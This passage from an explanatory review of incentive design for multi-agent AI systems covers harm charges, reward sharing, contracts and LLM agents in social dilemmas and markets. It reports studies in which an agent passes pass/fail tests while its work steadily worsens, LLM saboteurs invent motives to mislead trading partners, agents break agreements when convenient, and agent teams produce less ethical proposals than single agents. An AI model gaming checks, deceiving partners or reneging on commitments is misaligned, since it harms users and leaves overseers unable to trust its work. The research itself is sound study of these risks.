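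The agents' scripts ignored the charge, so toxicity could hardly have changed. Average toxicity and its variation between seeds were the same to four decimal places at every harm share, so the agents almost certainly did exactly the same work each time. Measured welfare therefore falls in a straight line as the harm share rises.

Aiersilan and Savitt report neither the harm nor total welfare, but both can be calculated from their figures. If each of the two agents bears a share ρ of the harm, together they bear 2ρ times the harm. Measured welfare falls by 329.65 as ρ goes from 0 to 1, so the harm is half of that, about 164.8. At ρ = 0.3, this predicts a measured welfare of 262.1 − 0.6 × 164.8 = 163.2, which matches the published figure. If the harm is counted only once, total welfare is about 97 at every value of ρ.

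| Harm share of each agent | Toxicity | Measured welfare (published) | Agents' payments for harm (calculated) | Total welfare (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 262.1 | 0 | 97.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 229.2 | 33.0 | 97.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.315 | 163.2 | 98.9 | 97.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97.3 | 164.8 | 97.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.315 | 31.4 | 230.8 | 97.3 |
| 1 | 0.315 | −67.5 | 329.7 | 97.3 |

The calculation assumes that both agents pay, and a rough check supports this. At a toxicity of 0.315, the average piece of accepted work has an expected harm of 0.63 and a surplus of 1.055. A harm of 165 therefore implies roughly 260 pieces of work with a combined surplus of about 275, close to the 262 that the agents earned when they paid for no harm. Taxes and similar costs could explain the difference, and if part of it is tax that someone else received, total welfare would be somewhat above 97. If only one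 agent paid, the harm would be 330, which implies about 520 pieces of work and a surplus of about 550, twice what the agents earned.

So the negative figure at ρ = 1 comes from charging the agents twice for the same harm, and does not mean their work did more harm than good. Agents that cared about money would still have a reason to leave, because their average soundness of 0.685 is below the 0.71 needed to break even when they pay for all of the harm. At a harm share of 0.5, they would break even at 0.60, and the average piece of work would be profitable for them as well as worthwhile for everyone.

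### Why a less honest population can score higher

SWARM's web page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems*, describes a "purity paradox" in which populations with only 20% honest agents achieve 55% higher welfare than entirely honest populations. The page calls this a measurement artefact that disappears once the harm share is 0.5 or more.

The turning point is 0.5 because measured welfare leaves out some of the harm when the two agents' shares sum to less than 1. When each share is below 0.5, this omission raises measured welfare more for populations that cause more harm.

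Lower soundness reduces the surplus from each piece of work, but less honest agents could still come out ahead by doing more work. Suppose one population completes 100 pieces with a soundness of 0.8, while another completes 271 with a soundness of 0.6. If nobody pays for harm, measured welfare is 140 in the first population and 217 in the second, which is 55% higher. Total welfare is 100 in the first and zero in the second. The web page does not describe the method behind its figures, so the amount of work is only a likely explanation.

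The same thing seems to have happened in one of the seven scenarios. A population with three threshold dancers had the highest toxicity, 0.353, and the highest measured welfare, 354.8, compared with 0.300 and 181.4 in the baseline scenario. Leaving aside taxes and reputation, these figures imply that the population with threshold dancers did about 377 pieces of work and the baseline population about 165. After subtracting the harm, total welfare would be about 89 with the threshold dancers and 82 in the baseline, so the population that did more than twice as much work was hardly better off.

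The web page also reports a 43% advantage for honesty when the harm share is at least 0.5, based on 21 configurations. This is also consistent with the accounting, but a harm share above 0.5 exaggerates the advantage because measured welfare then counts some of the harm twice.

### When agents can refuse bad work

In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt paired the harm charge with an adaptive acceptance threshold. At a harm share of 1, toxicity was 34% lower and measured welfare 137% higher than with a fixed threshold. They also report that welfare recovered substantially when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection. They now think the collapse in the main experiment came from the scripted agents' inability to adapt rather than from the harm charge itself.

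This is the best evidence in the study that a harm charge can improve safety, and it fits the theory that an agent with a larger harm share should accept only sounder work. But the paper includes only a summary of the experiment, without details on how the threshold adapted or how much work the agents turned down.

The 137% rise is also in measured welfare, which is a poor guide to total welfare when the harm share is 1. At that share, with the payoffs used so far, work with soundness p adds 7p − 5 to measured welfare but 5p − 3 to total welfare. Refusing work with a soundness of 0.65 would therefore raise measured welfare by 0.45 and lower total welfare by 0.25, so some of the reported gain could have come from refusing useful work. Running the experiment at a harm share of 0.5 would avoid this problem.

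### Strict rules, audits and fading reputations

Aiersilan and Savitt also compared a baseline without rules to a scenario with a 10% tax, frequent audits and quick suspensions. Toxicity was 0.300 in both, but measured welfare was 40% lower under the strict rules. They describe this loss as the cost of governance.

However, the two scenarios had different agents. The baseline had three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver. The strict scenario added a second opportunist and an adversary. If the rules kept toxicity at 0.300 despite these additions, they may have helped. The strict scenario also had higher gains from good work, higher losses from bad work and a higher reputation weight.

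The reputation weight w was 1 in four scenarios, 1.5 in the strict one, 2 in one with many adversaries and 2.5 in one about collusion. The payoffs and the mix of agents changed along with w, so the study can't isolate the effect of w. It also can't show the effect of the surplus share θ, which was always 0.5.

Aiersilan and Savitt made a fairer comparison by changing one rule at a time. Raising the tax from 0 to 30% cut measured welfare from 136 to 72, and toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. They call the tax a pure loss, but measured welfare leaves out the revenue, which someone receives. Part of the fall was probably a real loss, though, because the tax appears to have reduced the amount of work. Like a flat fee on every software change, the tax gave agents no reason to do better work.

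Audits had almost no effect on toxicity, which was 0.2985 without audits and 0.2998 when half of all work was audited. Measured welfare fell from 112 to 107. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that the penalties were too weak or that a few audits deter as much as many. The second explanation can't be right, because toxicity was just as low with no audits. The simplest explanation is that the agents were scripted and so couldn't be deterred.

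In another set of runs, reputation scores faded by a fixed percentage each round. Toxicity was 0.303 and measured welfare 108 when scores kept 70% of their value each round, compared with 0.292 and 118 when they did not fade. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that fading scores discourage cooperative agents, but scripted agents have no motivation to lose. Fading may instead have made it harder to tell good partners from bad ones. It also lowers measured welfare directly, because agents' payoffs include their reputation. The difference in toxicity is larger than the typical variation between seeds, and the difference in measured welfare is roughly equal to it. But scripted agents can't work harder to rebuild a fading score, so these runs are weak evidence that platforms should keep old reputations.

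Toxicity can look acceptable even when a market has failed. In the scenario with many adversaries, half of the eight agents were adversarial. Toxicity was 0.308, about the same as in the baseline, but the safety rules eventually shut the system down and all work stopped. Toxicity is measured only on accepted work, so it doesn't include the value of good work that never happened. SWARM's *System-Wide Risk Evaluation for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the page for the project's software, reports that the collapse occurs between 37.5% and 50% adversarial agents, and that adjusting the rules delayed it but did not prevent it.

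### An agent that learned to pass the test

In one companion experiment, a self-optimizing agent, which could adapt to its incentives, cut its costs by 98% over 20 rounds and 579 interactions while its work got steadily worse. It still passed the pass-or-fail tests, which measured how often partners accepted its work and whether it met a benchmark. Measures based on soundness, including the trend in toxicity and the variation in quality, each showed the decline.

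Such an agent has little reason to do better than the pass mark. If the coder passed at a soundness of 0.7 and nobody charged it for defects, its only reason to reach 0.9 would be its share of the surplus. A charge that fell as soundness rose would reward every improvement. The result still depends on the measures of soundness being hard to game, and the agent in this experiment was not trying to game them. An agent paid according to these measures might learn to game them, just as SWARM's deceptive agents can score well without making progress.

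Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge several of these limits. They have not calibrated the soundness formula against human judgments, and their rules for accepting work are simpler than a real platform's. The simulation records taxes, suspensions and audits, but the scripted agents do not change their behaviour in response. All the agents belong to known types, while a real platform would also have unknown ones. A limited budget kept their tests with language models small.

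### Learning agents that share their rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn more reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used it in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* to test how much reward agents must share before they stop harming one another. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate.

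If one of the two programmers deciding whether to document their code stops while the other continues, the one who stops gains two hours instead of one, and the other loses an hour. When each keeps a share s of their own reward and gives the rest to the other, the one who stops gets 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1. This is no better than the 1 they would get by continuing as long as s is at most 2/3, so each programmer has to give the other at least a third of their reward to remove the gain from stopping.

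Sharing moves reward between the agents without changing the sum, so a rise in the sum is a real gain for the group. In SWARM, by contrast, a higher harm share lowers the sum even if the agents behave the same way.

An earlier paper by Willis and his co-authors, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), calculated self-interest levels for simpler games. It found that adding players can have very different effects in games that look alike. In some, cooperation is no harder in a larger group if the agents can use the right pattern of transfers, while in others a large group may have to share almost all of its rewards.

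The 2025 experiments used more complicated games, in which agents move around a map. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left in a patch, and never grow back once the patch is empty. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river.

Willis and colleagues first trained a single agent and then added others one at a time, without any sharing. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four preserved the apple patches, but groups of five to seven stripped them bare. Each agent keeps the whole benefit of picking an apple but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth, and that part shrinks as the group grows. Enlarging the group is therefore similar to lowering each agent's harm share, although it also means more agents are picking apples.

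The researchers then made the agents share more and more of their rewards. The table gives the group's average reward over five random seeds at settings near the self-interest level.

| Fraction that each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | not reported |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | not reported | 4,313 |

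Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. They treated a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the Clean Up estimate would also be between 0.29 and 0.33.

These levels are less demanding than they look. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward in a group of seven gives each of the others about 0.12, so it still values its own apples 2.5 times as much as anyone else's. In Clean Up the ratio is 2. Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, the multiple α of the group's payoff added to each agent's own, would be about 0.67 in the first game and 1 in the second. The level was infinite in their version of the commons because a player could always gain by taking slightly more than the ideal amount. It is finite for the learning agents because Willis and colleagues accepted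 any result not measurably worse than the best one.

In Commons Harvest, the reward nearly doubled when the fraction that agents kept fell from 0.33 to 0.29. Most larger fractions improved the reward only slightly, so testing only those would have suggested that sharing doesn't work. In Clean Up, the improvement was more gradual. At first, three agents cleaned the river at the start of each game and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with sharing, one of the three became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

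Because the agents kept training as sharing increased, some of the improvement could have come from extra practice. To check this, Willis and colleagues trained new groups of agents that already knew the game but had never met other players. These groups did not learn to cooperate without sharing, but they did with sharing at the self-interest level, where they performed slightly better than agents that shared everything equally. Equal sharing may make it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped.

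The new groups also cooperated when they shared slightly less than the self-interest level, although they took longer to learn. A group that has already learned to overharvest may therefore need a stronger incentive than one that is just starting.

### When better incentives are not the answer

Sharing did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms. Five agents eat mushrooms of several colours, and eating one makes more of the same colour grow. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, divided among all five, so the eater gets 0.4. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent usually does better by eating green mushrooms, because others then eat the additional green mushrooms and it receives a share each time. Private and shared gain therefore conflict less than they appear to.

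Agents that trained in the full group from the beginning ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and earned less as a result. Agents that started alone and met other players gradually learned to eat more green ones, because in a smaller group each agent gets a larger share of the reward from each green mushroom.

A simulation can produce a poor result even when the incentive is good, because the agents may have failed to learn what was good for them. Making them bear a larger share of the harm would not necessarily correct that. A coder that hasn't noticed that tests save it hours of repairs needs better information about the time it loses, at least for the part of the harm that it already bears.

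### Will agents agree to share?

In these experiments the researchers imposed the sharing. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, tested whether learning agents would choose to share. Their repeated prisoner's dilemma is the documentation game with every payoff lowered by 2. The joint reward is −2 at best and −4 when neither agent cooperates.

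| Rule for sharing | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Equal sharing, compulsory | −2 |
| Equal sharing in each round if both agents choose it | −4 |
| Agents can trade 50% of their rewards | −2 |
| Agents can trade 10% of their rewards at a time | −2 |

The option to share rewards did not by itself lead agents to cooperate, because each agent did best by refusing to share and then not cooperating. Trading rewards led to cooperation, although agents took a long time to learn it and at first drifted towards not cooperating. Trading likely worked because two agents who have exchanged half of their rewards can reverse the exchange only if both agree, so neither can take back its full reward when it stops cooperating.

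When agents traded shares of their rewards in steps of 10%, they ended up with about 40% of their own rewards and 60% of the other agent's. They shared more than they needed to, since each could have kept up to two thirds of its own rewards and still had a reason to cooperate.

Kölle and colleagues also tried a small version of Clean Up with two agents, one starting by the river and the other near the apples. Without reward sharing, the agents earned very little. When they had to share rewards equally, the agent by the river cleaned and the other picked apples. In another version, each agent proposed what fraction of its own reward an agent should keep, and the higher proposal applied to both. The agents again divided the work, but their joint reward reached only about 11, and it was unclear whether it would stay there. When three agents could share rewards, one learned to clean. Kölle and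 colleagues did not test larger groups, where finding a trade that everyone accepts could be much harder.

### Contracts that depend on what agents do

An agent can also promise to pay if it behaves in a certain way. The programmers could agree that whoever fails to write documentation pays the other 1.5 hours. A programmer who stops while the other continues then gains 0.5 hours instead of 2, which is less than the 1 hour gained by cooperating. Writing documentation is then the best choice whatever the other does, and nobody has to pay. Any payment above 1 hour would work.

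Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, added such agreements to games played by learning agents. One agent proposes a binding contract, which takes effect if the others accept. The researchers proved that if agents can see the whole state of the game and have a wide enough choice of contracts, the group gets the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium where agents act rationally at each stage.

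The tests covered groups of two, four and eight agents. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), describes single-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource. Contracts helped learning agents reach better joint outcomes in these games, too. However, the agent that proposes the contract can claim most of the gain, so an efficient contract is not necessarily fair.

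A contract can achieve more than a fixed share because it can target the harmful action directly, but it also needs more information. To enforce the documentation contract, someone has to check who wrote documentation, whereas sharing rewards requires only seeing what each agent earned.

### Sharing between agents does not protect outsiders

In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, everyone harmed by overharvesting or pollution is a player. A defective program also harms its users, who are not players, so sharing rewards between the coder and the reviewer would solve only part of the problem.

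Suppose the two agents bear none of the users' losses and pool all their own gains and losses, counting time spent as a loss. The coder still gains 1.5 from one more unit of soundness, but bears only half the loss from time spent testing. This has the same effect as doubling its incentive to 3, or 60% of the right amount. The remaining 40% is the benefit to the users, which is not in the pool. The agents would still ship any finished change with a soundness above 0.33.

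If each agent paid half of the users' losses as well, the pool would contain all the gain and all the harm. Both agents would have the right incentive to take care and would ship finished changes from 0.60. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that nobody can observe how hard each agent works. In Clean Up, an agent that spends its time cleaning picks fewer apples, so its effort visibly lowers its reward. A human coder could claim to have spent more hours on testing, and the reviewer would pay for half of them.

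## How do language-model agents behave under such payoffs?

In the experiments described earlier, promised rewards did little to make language models work harder. But choosing one option over another takes no extra effort, so a stated payoff might still affect a model's choices. Most researchers test this with games in which each agent can gain at its partners' expense, and a few have also looked at harm to people outside the group.

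### Does the size of the payoff matter?

In standard game theory, the units of a payoff don't affect an agent's choices. If a platform multiplied all of the coder's gains, charges and costs by 100, the coder would run the same tests and accept the same changes.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave this way. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation, and tried to keep their own penalties low. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language of the prompt and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. Each model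 played 2,000 games.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any factor | Highest | Pattern as penalties grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Fell, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rose, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | High throughout |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rose steeply |

All five differences are too large to be due to chance. The average over the five models varied by only 15 percentage points, because some models became more cooperative while others became less so. Overall, the models became more cooperative as the penalties grew, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

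Han and colleagues compared this trend with an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy those who earn more. In that model, larger payoffs make the defectors' advantage matter more relative to chance, so defection spreads, as it did in all 80 versions they tried. The contrast with the language models doesn't refute the evolutionary theory, since the language models weren't copying one another. The more relevant prediction is that a selfish player who knows the game ends after ten rounds should always defect, whatever the size of the penalties. None of the language models came close to doing so.

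The largest changes occurred when the penalties were small and often fractional. The models may process decimals differently from whole numbers, or the interrogation story may influence them more when the penalties look trivial. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Telling a model that it was selfish or cooperative had inconsistent effects. At the two smallest factors, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. At larger factors, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, GPT showed almost no difference, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. The story in the prompt may partly explain this, because a "cooperative" suspect can also mean one who helps the police.

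The models' choices also depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. An agent that mostly repeats its previous move is hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

A platform that tests its agents with a charge of 0.12 can't assume they will behave the same way when it restates every amount in cents. But Han and colleagues changed all the payoffs together, so their results don't show what happens when only the charge for harm rises. They also never paired two different models.

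### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Changing the rules of a game had clearer effects than changing its units. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximize its own points.

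The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it used reasoning.

In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The four mechanisms change this game as follows:

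- **Repetition.** The same two agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time. If both always cooperate, each expects 10 points over an average of five rounds. An agent that defects at once, and whose partner then defects for good, expects 3 + 4 = 7.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round but see what their new partner did in recent rounds. In one version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
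- **Mediation.** An agent can let a mediator choose for it. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. An agent whose partner has delegated gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. If the partner defects directly, delegating still brings 1, the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than any other choice.
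- **Contracts.** Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, like the programmers' contract about documentation.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational agents, although constant defection remains an equilibrium.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0% means they earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a calculation that repeatedly increased the share of models that earned more and reduced the share of those that earned less.

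| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection for earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, simple version | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selecting agents for their earnings made cooperation rarer when no mechanism supported it, and almost universal with repetition, mediation or a contract. If users replace agents that earn too little, the rules of the game will matter even more over time than they do at first.

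Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at promoting cooperation. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated less when another round was more likely, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

Reputation worked much better in ALIGN and RepuNet than in *CoopEval*. ALIGN's prompts stated that future agents might act on what they read, and RepuNet instructed half of its agents to be altruistic. *CoopEval* gave its agents only a record of moves and told them to maximize their points. Language models may therefore need to be told what a reputation score is for before they treat it as valuable.

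Contracts did best partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did. The trust game was the hardest, and for most models only 50% to 67% of proposals did so.

Each combination of models played each game only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. The program also enforced the contracts by moving the points automatically.

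### A market with saboteurs

Contracts did much worse in a simulated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one good, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two. It therefore had to trade, but it could accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to maximize their own gains and told them they had no obligation to cooperate.

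The researchers added scripted saboteurs that always cheated. Four arrived after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, when saboteurs made up nearly half of the market. The table gives the average earnings of an honest agent under each set of rules.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50, without saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator carries out the trade if both sides delegate | 359 | 1,556 |
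| Agents can cut and form trading links | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a fine of 6 for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Agents can file complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than messages alone. Ng and Shen studied what keeps such a market from collapsing, but the market without a formal mechanism never came close to collapse. Honest agents in that market earned 318 in the first 50 rounds and 283 in the last 50. They could see how often each partner had cheated, and they met the same neighbours repeatedly, so the basic market already had a good deal of reputation and repetition.

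The mediator removed the risk of cheating from any trade that both sides delegated to it, and it charged no fee. Agents used it for 58% of trades, and their earnings rose even as saboteurs arrived. Contracts, however, required a proposal, a signature and then delivery, and one side or the other broke 21% of those that came due. Ng and Shen blame the poor result on the small number of trades, 2,717 compared with 12,563 in the market with messages only. But earnings were only 7% lower than in that market, so the average trade under contract must have been worth over four times as much. Trade volume is therefore a poor measure of how well these markets worked.

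The complaints procedure was designed to be unattractive. Filing a complaint cost 1, a successful one brought 3 in compensation, and an invalid one led to a further fine of 2. The victim therefore gained 2 by winning and lost 3 by losing, so it needed at least a 60% chance of success to break even.

Agents could pay 1 to punish another agent by taking 3 from it. Ng and Shen say punishment failed because everyone left it to others. If that were the whole explanation, the market should have done about as well as the one with messages only, since unused punishments do no damage. Instead, agents earned 41% less even before any saboteurs arrived. They may have wasted money punishing one another, or the run may have gone badly by chance.

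The researchers ran each set of rules only once, so the ranking is uncertain. When they replaced the scripted saboteurs with language models that had simple instructions to cause harm, honest agents earned 14% more. That gain is about as large as the mediator's 15% lead over the market where agents could change their links. Ng and Shen suggest that the clumsy language-model saboteurs helped by trading more, but the gain could also be chance variation between runs.

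They then tried five more sets of instructions for the saboteurs. The most effective set reduced honest agents' earnings by 13%. These saboteurs cited real trades but invented motives for them, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents could verify the trades but not the motives, and they traded less with each other as a result. Only the market with a mediator faced these saboteurs, so their effect on the other markets is unknown.

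### Agents that break their contracts

Language models may not keep a contract that no program enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated agreements in ordinary language and then chose whether to carry them out. They tended to break agreements when convenient. Forbidding breaches in the prompt, or letting the agents deal with each other repeatedly, made them more reliable but often reduced their gains substantially.

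The agents also negotiated poorly. They achieved less than a simple program that made gradual concessions, and they left out clauses for different circumstances, although such clauses are easy to write in ordinary language. For example, a coder and a reviewer might agree that the coder will run extra tests whenever a change affects private data. If they leave this clause out, the reviewer can't hold the coder to running those tests.

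The penalty for breaking a promise may also fail to influence the agent as intended. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) deals with sellers on a platform that receives complaints but cannot tell whether they are true. The usual theory assumes that a seller calculates its best response to the penalty. A language model's response also depends on its prompt, so a penalty large enough to deter a perfectly rational seller may not change what the model does.

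It is safer for a platform to hold the reviewer's payment in a deposit until the review is complete, so that the reviewer can't take the money and skip the work. The mediator in Ng and Shen's market did something similar, and agents could benefit from it without understanding future penalties.

### Situations that a contract can't distinguish

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that when contracts can't distinguish all the relevant situations, some welfare is lost even if the contracts are perfectly enforced, and no common mechanism can eliminate the loss.

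Suppose a coder works alone, keeps the whole surplus and pays for expected harm. Half of its changes affect private data, and a defect in one of these costs users 4, while a defect in any other change costs them nothing. The platform can't tell the two kinds apart, even afterwards, so it charges the average of 2 for every defect.

One more unit of soundness is worth 7 to everyone together if the change affects private data and 3 if it doesn't, but the coder gains 5 either way. With the smooth testing costs used earlier, the coder raises the soundness of every change by 0.20, when it should raise soundness by 0.28 for changes that affect private data and 0.12 for the others. The average net gain per change is 0.50 instead of 0.58, and no other single charge would give a higher average.

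The coder might know which changes are sensitive, but it would have no reason to use this knowledge if it cared only about its own payoff. Huang and colleagues show that prosocial agents, which also give weight to others' welfare, can reduce the loss. If the coder gives equal weight to its own payoff and to total welfare, it raises soundness by 0.24 for sensitive changes and 0.16 for the others.

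| Coder | Improvement in sensitive changes | Improvement in other changes | Average net gain to everyone | Coder's own average net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives half its weight to total welfare | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Cares only about total welfare | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Caring halfway removes three quarters of the loss. The coder earns 0.02 less per change than a selfish one, while everyone together gains 0.06.

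According to Ng and Shen, Huang and colleagues made their agents prosocial by adding an instruction to maximize the group's welfare. Such an instruction is easy to add but worth testing before relying on it, because some of Han and colleagues' models became less cooperative when the prompt called them cooperative. The designer also has to decide who belongs to the group. A coder instructed to consider the reviewer's welfare but not the users' would do nothing extra to protect private data.

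Erlei and Meub (2026) compared the effects of legal rules and agents' preferences in the same market. Copies of GPT-5.1 bought and sold services whose quality the buyer couldn't judge, as when a mechanic decides whether a car needs a new engine. When agents dealt with each other only once, trade mostly broke down unless the market had a liability rule or the sellers' instructions gave them a preference for efficiency, meaning a larger total gain.

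This is some of the most direct evidence that liability can help when language models deal with each other. However, in the standard version of this game, a liable seller has to provide a service that solves the buyer's problem, so the seller no longer has the option of doing too little. A harm share leaves that option open and relies on the seller to respond to the charge. The buyer is also a party to the deal and can refuse it, unlike the users of defective software.

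### What a considerate agent risks

An agent that cares about others can lose out to partners that don't. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets nothing, instead of the 1 it would get by defecting too. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and did worse than if everyone had defected. On a scale where 0% is universal defection and 100% is full cooperation, it scored −13% in the equal mix of models and −34% against the population that remained after selection.

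In some cases, GPT-4o identified defection as the better choice but picked at random to stay unpredictable, so its cooperation may not have been an attempt at kindness. Its losses show that unconditional cooperation can lead to worse payoffs, whatever the reason for it.

Mechanisms don't completely remove this risk. With contracts in place, Claude achieved only 56% of the possible gain in the equal mix, while Gemini without reasoning achieved 114%. Gemini could earn more than it would have under full cooperation because contracts moved points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games. Claude's score rose to 80% after selection reduced the number of agents that occasionally defected.

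A platform that ranks agents by their earnings could therefore drive out the considerate ones. The prosocial coder gives up only 0.02 per change, but a client choosing between two otherwise identical agents would still see that the selfish one earns more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* argues that in an open system, designers can't assume that every agent has the same moral instructions, or that instructions to sacrifice payoff will survive as agents become better optimized. It recommends changing the interaction so that selfish agents also have a reason to cooperate.

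On the other hand, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Align Once* that one agent trained to cooperate could spread cooperation to untrained agents just by talking to them. They tested this in the Red-Black Game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between teams. If the effect is reliable, a platform might need to train only some of its agents. But the trained agents would still be open to exploitation until the others began to cooperate, and a saboteur could also try to influence the untrained agents by talking to them.

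Considerate agents can also protect themselves by using a mediator or contract wherever one is available and relying on goodwill only for what these can't cover. An agent that delegates to the mediator in the example above loses nothing if its partner defects. Ng and Shen suggest combining a mediator with prosocial instructions as a next step, but they haven't tested the combination.

### Agents that work for someone else

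In most of these games, an agent gains or loses points through its own choices. Agents doing real work usually pursue a goal for someone else, and that goal may not include the harm at all.

*House Rules* introduces Game of Agents, a test environment for studying such arrangements. Language models compete at poker, buy and sell code, and talk in a public chat. Researchers can change how the agents earn their scores, whether they can review their purchases, and who pays for them. Like a reviewer with a harm share of 0, an agent that buys code with someone else's money has little reason to check it first. Reviews give a seller a reputation, and the scoring rule determines whether the seller benefits from protecting it.

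Researchers at Anthropic have studied teams of agents whose work could harm the public. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), they compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. They gave the agents a business goal but no payments, and measured how well the agents achieved the goal and how closely they followed ethical standards.

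Ten of the 12 tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which American regulators had accused a company of breaking the law. One client, for example, wanted to increase a bank's profits from loans, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discrimination. In the consulting teams, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and produced a joint proposal. A language model then graded each proposal on its quality as business advice and on how well it followed principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

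The other two tasks were software projects. In one, agents built a program that recommended news articles, and false articles tended to attract more views. In the other, they built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases. The researchers measured ethics in these tasks by the shares of false articles and missed cases.

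They ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
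| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. In consulting, part of the difference arose because single agents refused the job more often, which gave them a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, more than three quarters of the ethics gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

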